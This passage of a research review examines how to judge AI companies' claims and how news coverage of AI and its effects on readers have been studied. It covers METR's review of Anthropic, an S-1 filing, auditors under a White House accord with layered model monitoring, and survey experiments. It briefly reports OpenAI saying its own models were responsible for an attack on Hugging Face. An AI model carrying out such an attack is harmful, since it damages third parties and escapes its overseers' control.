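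Anthropic may have published its honest best guess, but it also had reasons to keep the number low, since passing a warning threshold invites scrutiny. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those reasons affected the figure, so a blanket discount on company claims is unreliable. A reader who assumes that all AI companies exaggerate and cuts their figures by a quarter would turn "a little under 2" into about 1.5, which is further from METR's estimate than Anthropic's own figure.

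Public releases aren't always enough to check claims about AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that its pace had jumped once and was otherwise unchanged. The acceleration became clear only when unreleased models were included. He suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

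Most people who heard of METR's work probably read or heard only a one-sentence summary. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story on Scripps News, reported in a one-line summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. That line states the main finding fairly, but it leaves out the wide range, the restriction to well-specified tasks and the redactions.

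### Company reports and demonstrations

A company's report can reach a conclusion that is probably true without giving readers enough evidence to believe it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

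Demonstrations are even weaker evidence, because the company chooses what to show. If a robot folds a shirt successfully in one attempt out of five, a company that films ten attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of recording at least one success it can publish. Customers can also mistake human work for AI, as users of the shopping app Nate allegedly did with the work of a call centre. A demonstration is better evidence when outsiders can choose the task and repeat it as often as they like.

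### Claims in a securities filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Congress later gave companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. The Commission reviews filings for completeness but doesn't vouch for them, and accountants audit the financial figures, not claims about what an AI model can do.

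A securities filing makes a false claim more expensive for a company, but it doesn't verify the claim. It also encourages companies to warn about everything, because investors can sue over a danger that was left out. A boast in a filing therefore deserves some extra weight, and a vague warning rather less.

In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment,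 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on its expectations of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". People outside the company cannot know whether METR's assessment prompted the change, but they can compare the two versions of the filing, which is seldom possible when an executive changes his message in interviews.

### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

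On September 29, 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team makes sure this monitoring works, an independent external auditor assesses the controls, and a committee of the board receives reports from all of them. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire the external auditors by December 31.

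Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the arrangement partly as a way to build public confidence. But the Accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The auditors report to the company's board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish anything. If the findings stay private, the public will know only that an audit took place.

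The companies will also choose the auditors, which may make the audits less reliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so it's unclear which mattered most, and AI models are much harder to measure than pollution. Still, the Accord's system is more like Gujarat's old arrangement than the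 new one.

### Whether a certificate changes public trust

Researchers have run only a few experiments on certificates for AI, and the results conflict. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). A certification label increased people's trust in the AI systems described to them and their willingness to use those systems, particularly where a mistake would have serious consequences. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy more than those about how well a system worked.

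The results of *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), a preregistered online experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, were less encouraging. Seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If that is right, the choice of auditor will matter a great deal. Americans trust independent experts on AI far more than they trust AI companies, so a certificate from a university might persuade many people when one from an industry body would not. In both studies, people answered questions about systems they had only read about, and their answers may not match what they would do.

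A label that raises trust doesn't necessarily help people trust the right things. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied websites' privacy certificates in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011). Sites certified by TRUSTe, a lenient issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites, probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. A stricter issuer's certificate was a somewhat useful sign that a site could be trusted. Warnings can also mislead people. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines. Readers believed those headlines less but believed the unmarked false ones more, as if someone had checked them. Similarly, publicity about a few AI products that fail a test could make untested products look safe.

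Everyone in an experiment's label group sees the label, but outside experiments most people never hear that anyone checked a claim. If a certificate raises trust by 10 points among people who notice it, and one in twenty do, average trust rises by half a point. Checks can still affect the public indirectly. A hospital may refuse to buy software that failed a test, an editor may drop a story, or a company may tone down an announcement because it expects someone like Bloom to reply. But people who don't know which claims have passed a check can't trust those claims more because of it. A company that submits to a rigorous audit then gets little public credit, though it still pays for the audit and risks an embarrassing finding.

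## How the news covers AI

Most people learn from the news whether anyone has checked a claim about AI. Journalists decide which announcements to report, whom to ask about them and how much doubt to put in the headline. Some critics accuse them of repeating companies' sales talk, and others of frightening their readers. Researchers can test both complaints because they have rated the tone of tens of thousands of AI stories. They know less about how reporters and editors produce those stories.

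### How an AI story gets made

A story about a new AI model usually starts with a press release, a company blog post or an executive's post on X. The company may send the material to chosen reporters a day or two early if they agree not to publish before a set time. This gives them time to read a long technical document, but it also lets the company exclude a reporter whose last story it disliked. Other reporters have to catch up within hours. Reporters then look for people to quote. The company has a spokesperson ready, while a university researcher may take a day to reply and often hasn't used the model yet. An editor usually writes the headline. After publication, the newsroom can see how many people opened the story, and editors may assign more stories like those that did well.

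Researchers have studied several of these steps, but mostly in news about other subjects. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin (2008) traced more than 2,000 items in British newspapers and found that 60% came wholly or mainly from news agencies or public relations material. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 British university press releases on health research with the original papers and the resulting news stories. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was careful. Much of the exaggeration that readers might blame on journalists therefore came from the releases. The exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage. Nobody seems to have traced AI companies' announcements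 in the same way.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) studied experiments in which the website Upworthy showed random groups of visitors different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3%, so a headline that would have drawn 1,000 clicks drew about 23 more. In *Audience Clicks and News Placement*, Angela Lee, Seth Lewis and Matthew Powers (2014) found that clicks at three US newspaper websites influenced where editors later placed stories on the page. It's plausible that clicks also lead editors to commission more alarming stories about AI, but that is an assumption, as is the idea that reporters write more kindly about a company that gives them early access.

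### The complaint that the news promotes AI

The best evidence on AI stories themselves concerns the choice of sources. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The institute's later review, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes Canadian research that also found very few critical voices in established media. Quoting a professor doesn't always solve the problem, because many AI researchers have ties to companies. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) examined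 the use of academic sources in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) checked whether the people quoted in news articles had a stake in the AI product being discussed. Their coders read 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. They counted university researchers as having a stake if those researchers were developing the system.

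| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

These figures don't prove that sources set the tone. A reporter covering a launch will call the maker, and one investigating a faulty product will look for its victims. Reporters can also disagree with the people they quote. Among *New York Times* articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*. But companies clearly had more chances to speak than their critics. Someone from business appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, a politician or official in 35 and an activist in eight.

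In the whole sample, 46% of articles stressed benefits and 37% stressed costs. Benefits led because of the *Journal*, a business paper that published nearly half of the articles. In the other two papers combined, 34% stressed benefits and 46% stressed costs.

Few of the articles used the language of hype, and those that did usually had only a sentence or two of it, linked to someone from the industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common, and over half of the articles mentioned its shortcomings. So the leading US newspapers were mostly not hyping AI in that period, though the number of AI stories had fallen since 2019 and didn't surge until 2023.

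The complaint fits business reporting better. Three Danish journalists, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, coded 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies for *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026). They rated 47% as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative, and the trade press was more positive than the national news media. A third of the articles were mainly about companies' strategy and positioning, while companies that didn't use AI got little attention. A manager who read these stories could easily have concluded that almost every rival was using AI successfully, but according to figures the researchers cite, 42% of Danish companies used it.

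Health coverage has also been mostly positive about AI. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* rated 78 of 90 newspaper articles, most of them British, as positive or hopeful and only four as negative. More recent health coverage looks less enthusiastic. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 items about the use of language models in health, published between December 2022 and December 2024, from US news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The news was the least positive of the five, with a neutral tone on average, and it was more likely than the press releases to mention AI's errors and biases (79% against 57%). The researchers didn't match each release with the stories it led to, so they can't say whether reporters added the doubts. Their software also judged tone by counting emotional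 words, so words about disease could make a favorable story seem less positive.

Researchers don't appear to have published a count of who gets quoted in AI stories from 2025 or 2026. Vestergaard and colleagues recommend hearing from more types of sources, but they coded tone, topic and type of outlet, not who was quoted. The media-analysis firm CARMA found that chief executives were AI's most prominent advocates in the news in early 2026, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds*. That suggests executives still got plenty of coverage, but it doesn't show how often stories included a response to them.

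### The complaint that the news spreads fear

People who work on AI have long complained that the press is too negative about it, often blaming pictures from the *Terminator* films for the public's worries. Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal tested this in 2020 with sentiment analysis, in which software rates a text as positive or negative. They applied Google's tool to news about AI from 1956 to 2018 and found no evidence of a negative bias. Biały and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of 2,240 articles in German newspapers, 86% of which were positive.

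Coverage became more critical during the 2010s. For *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman analysed 3,098 articles published between 2010 and 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Journalists paid increasing attention to risks such as surveillance and biased data, although benefits still dominated before ChatGPT. In technology news, the shares of positive and negative coverage have both grown since 2022, according to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025).

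It's unfair to call AI coverage negative without comparing it with other news, because most newspapers devote a lot of space to things going wrong. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024, with 4,000 articles from the same outlets that weren't mainly about AI. The outlets were 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and two AI models rated all the articles. In North America, AI stories were less often negative (33%) than other stories (41%), but more often negative than AI stories in the other regions (13% to 15%).

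The models also wrote a one-sentence moral for each story. North American AI stories were about 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to get a cautionary moral, for example about risk or regulation. After the researchers allowed for the stories' general tone, the gap shrank to 5 points. The comparison is limited because the 4,000 other articles weren't a random sample of the news. They had all turned up in a search for "AI". The Chinese articles came from English-language outlets in a country where the state controls the press, so their cheerful tone is weak evidence of what independent reporters there would write.

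News articles in these years rarely raised the fear of human extinction. Of the 208 that Vicsek and colleagues read, only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned mass job losses. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 free-to-read articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. With the help of an AI model, they found that 40% of the articles (12,385) reported some harm from AI. Of the American articles in that group, 37% mentioned economic, social or environmental harms such as inequality, and 31% mentioned criminal or other malicious uses. Only 20% mentioned unsafe or failing AI systems, a category that includes everything from a chatbot's poor reasoning to a loss of human control.

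The kinds of harm reported varied between countries. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles that reported harm and 25% of the Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 26% of the Israeli articles and 16% of the Indian ones. Readers in different countries may therefore be worrying about different things when they tell pollsters that AI worries them.

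In the United States, the mix also depended on the outlet's politics. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content more often than left-wing ones (36% of articles against 25%), but they usually described different victims. They complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour. On safety, the right wrote more about AI wiping out humanity and the left about AI being unreliable. Right-wing outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, so their figures are the least certain. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2024), an earlier analysis of 7,840 articles, found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI overall, mainly because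 they worried more that it would magnify social biases.

Coverage seems to have become more negative in 2026, though the main evidence comes from CARMA, which sells media analysis to companies and their communications staff. Marketing-Interactive reports that in CARMA's samples, positive coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) reports that only 32% of the 3,481 articles CARMA analysed from July to September were positive. Doglu's headline was that fear had overtaken excitement by 38% to 32%, but those figures are for September alone. Over the whole quarter, 59% of coverage still presented AI as an opportunity.

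The same figures show a milder change than the headline suggests. Positive articles fell by 15 points between the first half of the year and the third quarter, but articles that CARMA called balanced rose by 20 points, from 12% to 32%. The share that was neither positive nor balanced therefore fell from 41% to 36%. Journalists seem to have replaced praise more with mixed stories than with attacks. CARMA restricts access to its full report, so outsiders can't easily check how it sorted the articles.

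Reporters also had alarming events to cover, and frightening coverage of those events isn't evidence of bias. In July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to Doglu, CARMA found that the coverage began as a cybersecurity story and grew into a wider one about AI systems beyond human control.

### Why the counts of tone disagree

The table shows four of these counts, including one of headlines alone from *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*.

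| Source | What the researchers rated | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three US newspapers, July 2021–June 2022 | 46% | 37% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines, August 2024–July 2025 | 18% | 5% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | Headlines and subheadings of 498 Danish business stories, 2025 | 47% | 21% |
| CARMA, as reported by Marketing-Interactive | 6,006 articles from 45 markets, January–June 2026 | 47% | 28% |

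Headlines are short and often neutral, so studies of headlines find fewer positive and fewer negative stories than studies of full articles. Headline studies also disagree with one another. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a large global study in which negative headlines outnumbered positive ones. Researchers choose different outlets and search terms, and software can rate the same stories differently when its instructions change. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) used an AI model to rate science news, and the model rated more stories positive when its instructions left out the definitions of "positive" and "negative". Small differences between two studies therefore mean little, and a trend within one study, or a comparison like Piper and Pearman's, is more informative.

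The tone of coverage also doesn't show whether it is accurate. If a newspaper reports on ten medical tools and nine of them work, nine favourable stories and one critical one would be accurate, though a critic could call the coverage 90% positive. To show that the news promotes AI too much or spreads too much fear, researchers would have to check whether the claims in the stories were true, and none of these counts includes that check.

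Some faults in news coverage, such as omissions, don't affect its tone. Zhou and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the news items about language models in health explained how these differ from a search engine, for example that they compose answers from probabilities. A reader who doesn't know this may assume that a chatbot has looked up its medical advice. Coverage can also rest on an unstated assumption. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that portrayed AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Both optimistic and alarming articles can assume that the impact is unavoidable.

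### The claim that 95% of company AI projects fail

Headlines can drop the qualifications from sceptical claims about AI as easily as from boasts. In July 2025 Aditya Challapally and colleagues published *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops infrastructure for AI agents. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at four industry conferences. They wrote in the summary that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI.

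The number 95 matches a chart about tools built or adapted for a particular task, such as processing insurance claims. It showed that 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had reached a pilot (a small trial) and 5% had put one into successful use. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% consists of three groups:

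- 40% had never considered such a tool.
- 40% had considered one but hadn't run a pilot.
- 15% had run a pilot without reaching successful use.

So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, which is a poor result but far from a 95% failure rate. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better, and about 40% of organisations put them into use. The researchers thought these chatbots mostly helped individual workers without affecting company profits.

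The sample was also small and not random. If the chart describes the 52 organisations, 5% is only two or three of them. The researchers warned that their figures came from interviews, not official company reporting, and were only "directionally accurate".

On August 18, *Fortune* ran the story under a headline saying that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. In the report, 95% was the share of organisations that had seen no measurable return. The reporter didn't invent the switch from organisations to pilots, since the report's own summary also said that just 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were producing millions in value. American technology shares fell the next day. Some news reports named the MIT study as a cause, along with a recent remark by Sam Altman that investors were overexcited about AI.

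Headlines usually credited "MIT", which made the number sound like the finding of a whole university. The researchers blamed the failures largely on tools that couldn't remember or learn, and recommended AI agents that could, which is the kind of system NANDA's infrastructure is meant to support. Few readers would have known that the researchers had an interest in this explanation, which is a reason to discount the report somewhat, though it doesn't make the report wrong. The report also describes the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about what companies can do with AI now. An accurate headline, which would probably have drawn far fewer readers, would have said that three in four companies that tried a specialised AI tool had seen no lasting benefit, according to a small set of interviews.

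## What reading about AI does to opinions

Counting hopeful and alarming news stories doesn't show how they affect readers. Someone who opens a frightening article about AI may have chosen it because she was already frightened. To find out whether such articles change people's minds, researchers have to decide who reads them, usually in a survey experiment.

### How a survey experiment works

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people online and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. One group reads an article about the risks of AI, the other reads nothing, and then everyone answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and earlier opinions. If the readers rate AI at 3.2 on a seven-point scale and the others rate it at 4.0, the article probably caused the difference, within a margin of error that the researchers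 can calculate.

The method has limits. Participants are paid to read a text, usually answer questions minutes later, and seldom meet an opposing view in between. A newspaper reader might skip the same text, or read it, come across a rebuttal the next day and forget both within a month.

Participants may also notice an article's slant and give the opinion they think the researchers want. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 paper on factory robots, reports that people who read positively slanted newspaper articles judged the articles themselves very differently from people who read negatively slanted ones.

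Other participants hardly pay attention. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three-quarters of the people in each of their two German experiments, so they excluded only those who did it in five or more blocks. Some identical answers were probably sincere, but careless ones tend to make real effects harder to detect.

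These experiments also measured whether reading changed people's opinions, but not whether it brought their beliefs closer to the truth. A reader who becomes more worried after an accurate article hasn't made a mistake.

### Articles about benefits and risks

An early American experiment found that brief messages about AI had little effect on support for it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of 1,936 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Everyone saw a definition of AI. Some then read one sentence about how AI could improve lives, some read one about how it could end humanity, some read both, and a control group read neither. On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, the control group averaged 2.50, those who read only the hopeful sentence 2.59, and those who read only the alarming one 2.41. Neither of these two groups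 differed from the control group by more than chance could explain, though they did differ from each other.

The researchers also showed some participants pictures, which made no difference on their own. But support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the alarming sentence with film villains such as the Terminator. Each of the 16 combinations of text and picture had only about 120 people, so these extremes may be partly due to chance.

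Longer texts had larger effects. *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2025), by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen, reports a May 2024 experiment with a volunteer panel matched to the census. The researchers wrote one hopeful and one alarming mock news article, each a little over 400 words, on the same subjects, including jobs, health care and schools. The hopeful article promised personalised teaching, for example, while the alarming one warned that students might stop learning to write. Participants then rated AI's future impact on five areas of life from 1 to 7. The hopeful article raised the average rating by 0.40 and the alarming one lowered it by 0.80.

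The alarming article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and lowered trust in science by 0.22 points, while the hopeful one changed neither. The drop in trust in science needs to be replicated, because no other experiment on AI news described here measured trust in science in general.

The study has two weaknesses. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but the control group had no article to rush through. This left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the others. If the groups started out equal, at least a third of the readers were lost, and those who stayed were probably more attentive than the control group. The paper also prints the same pair of results, +0.24 and −0.67, for two different questions, one about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and one about support for developing it. Such a match is unlikely,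 so one pair may be a copying error. An error there would not affect the results for AI's impact.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short positive or negative one about AI and the environment. The positive text described how AI can save energy in buildings, and the negative one described how much electricity AI uses. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's environmental impact at 8.5, which is close to neutral. The positive text raised the rating by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29.4.

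The table converts the three sets of results into percentages of the full length of each scale.

| Experiment | What people read | Hopeful text | Alarming text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence | +2% | −2% |
| Palm and colleagues | About 400 words | +7% | −13% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | A short text on one subject | +10% | −15% |

More than one research team has found that a single reading can shift people's answers about AI, at least for a few minutes. The shifts are modest. After reading the alarming article in the Palm experiment, someone who had rated AI 4 out of 7 would typically rate it a little above 3.

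The alarming text had the larger effect in two of the three experiments. Bad news may be more persuasive, but the researchers may also have written a stronger alarming article than a hopeful one. An experiment would need many articles of each kind to separate these explanations, and each team used one text per side, or nearly so. Campaigners may also write more persuasive texts than academics. Between December 2022 and August 2024, FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies communication, tested ways of talking about AI's social effects with 8,255 people, according to the methods supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

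The further a question was from the subject of the text, the less the answers changed. In the environmental experiment, the negative text lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, about a third of its effect on the environmental question, and the positive text had no clear effect on them. The positive text made people more interested in thermostats that use AI but didn't change how much they planned to use AI in general. The negative text changed their general plans but not their interest in the thermostats. People also felt less informed about AI and the environment after reading any of the texts, perhaps because they found out how much they hadn't considered.

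Brodeur and colleagues attributed texts to either a scientist or a journalist, and the choice affected only one of many outcomes, a preference for fridges that use AI. They didn't test attributing texts to a company or a politician, so the result isn't evidence that people ignore the source when it has something to gain.

### Human-like wording

LaCroix and colleagues argue that words such as "hallucination" and "agent" mislead readers by suggesting human abilities, but they didn't test any readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested readers for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Between January and May 2026, they gave 718 Americans packets of seven or eight pages of real articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest what to watch or buy).

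The researchers edited each packet into two versions with the same content. They wrote in the human-like version that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much each group's answers changed on 13 outcomes, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors.

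An ordinary significance test can't show that something has no effect, so the researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made one. With the two technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

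In earlier experiments, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* by Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) and *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* by John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy (2025) also found no overall effect of such wording on how people judged AI products. The evidence is therefore fairly good that a single exposure to human-like wording does little to people's opinions of AI. The evidence is much weaker on whether years of hearing that computers "think" would do more, since nobody has run such an experiment.

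Hou and colleagues also gave 97 other people unedited articles about catastrophic risks, to check that their questions could detect a change in opinion. These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was over 147,000, which means their answers almost certainly changed, but not necessarily by much. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. Their rankings of how responsible users and developers are for harm involving AI changed little, as did their overall views on jobs. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about the AI system's own responsibility or about whether people could lose control of AI, even though loss of control is a common theme of such warnings.

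The researchers compared these 97 people only with their own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so part of that drop may come from the questions. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because they asked the same single question both times.

The German researchers found that wording did matter, but they changed more than the style. In their first experiment, 862 people read an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk, and it described the chatbot as precise and objective, as warm and empathetic, or in neither way.

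Calling the chatbot precise and objective raised trust in AI by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale among readers of the risk version, but not among readers of the progress version. When the chatbot had neither description, trust was 0.43 points higher among readers of the progress version than among readers of the risk version. With either description, this gap almost disappeared. Calling the chatbot precise and objective may have given readers of the risk version reassurance that readers of the progress version didn't need.

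Calling a chatbot precise makes a claim about its quality, whereas Hou and colleagues tried to keep the claims the same and change only the style. That may explain the different results. The German experiment also doesn't support the usual complaint about human-like language, because the machine-like description raised trust more than the human-like one.

In the second German experiment, 868 people read either a hopeful or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The article had no direct effect on how much they trusted AI afterwards. Their experience with the chatbot may have outweighed what they had read, or an article about jobs may have seemed irrelevant to a chatbot that explains science.

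### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI poses today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, discusses the editorial as one of several such complaints. Critics argue that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from harms such as biased software, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Some add that this distraction suits technology companies.

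In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments between February and June 2024 to test whether reading about existential risks from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. They recruited 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

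If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about present harms. The results were as follows.

- In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its ability to cause present harms by 0.18, the opposite of distraction.
- In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the only result that fits the critics' view.
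- In the third and largest, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe again, by 0.25 points on the five-point scale, but had no clear effect on any rating of present harms.

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four hypotheses would be expected to pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance, so the researchers made their tests stricter. Under the stricter tests, the 0.42 drop just missed significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, showed a small rise instead. The drop was probably due to chance, though a small distraction effect remains possible.

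Participants in every group of the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, quotes Gilardi as saying that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary, argues that worries about AI generally add to one another. It also notes that Hoes called extinction warnings "sci-fi doom", so she probably did not set out to defend them.

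However, the experiments asked people to rate each danger separately, so someone could rate two dangers at 9 out of 10 without giving up anything. Parliaments and regulators have to divide limited time between dangers. If a parliament has 20 days for hearings on AI and spends 8 of them on extinction, 12 are left for everything else, unless talk of extinction persuades it to add more days. For institutions, the question is whether warnings increase the total attention that AI gets by more than they use up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

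*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that one version of the institutional argument holds only if talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. The paper suggests that the first step may have cause and effect backwards, because ChatGPT could have brought in the investment, which could then have made people worry about extinction. Nobody seems to have tested the claim, for example by comparing how regulators spent their budgets before and after the wave of warnings in 2023.

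### Exaggeration and trust in the messenger

*The hype effect* found that exaggeration in news videos about AI had little direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists. In the study, 622 Americans each watched one of ten segments about self-driving cars or AI in finance. The segments varied in how much they exaggerated, whether the predicted outcome was good or bad, and who had supposedly produced them. Viewers who felt more anxious rated scientists, journalists and news organisations as less credible.

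That is weak evidence that hype is harmless. With ten segments, each had about 62 viewers, and comparing two groups of that size would often miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation. Anxiety also wasn't randomly assigned, so anxious viewers may have been less trusting to begin with. Most importantly, the viewers didn't find out afterwards whether the claims were true. The Bayes example in the discussion of company announcements assumes that people learn how often a speaker exaggerates, which takes more than one video.

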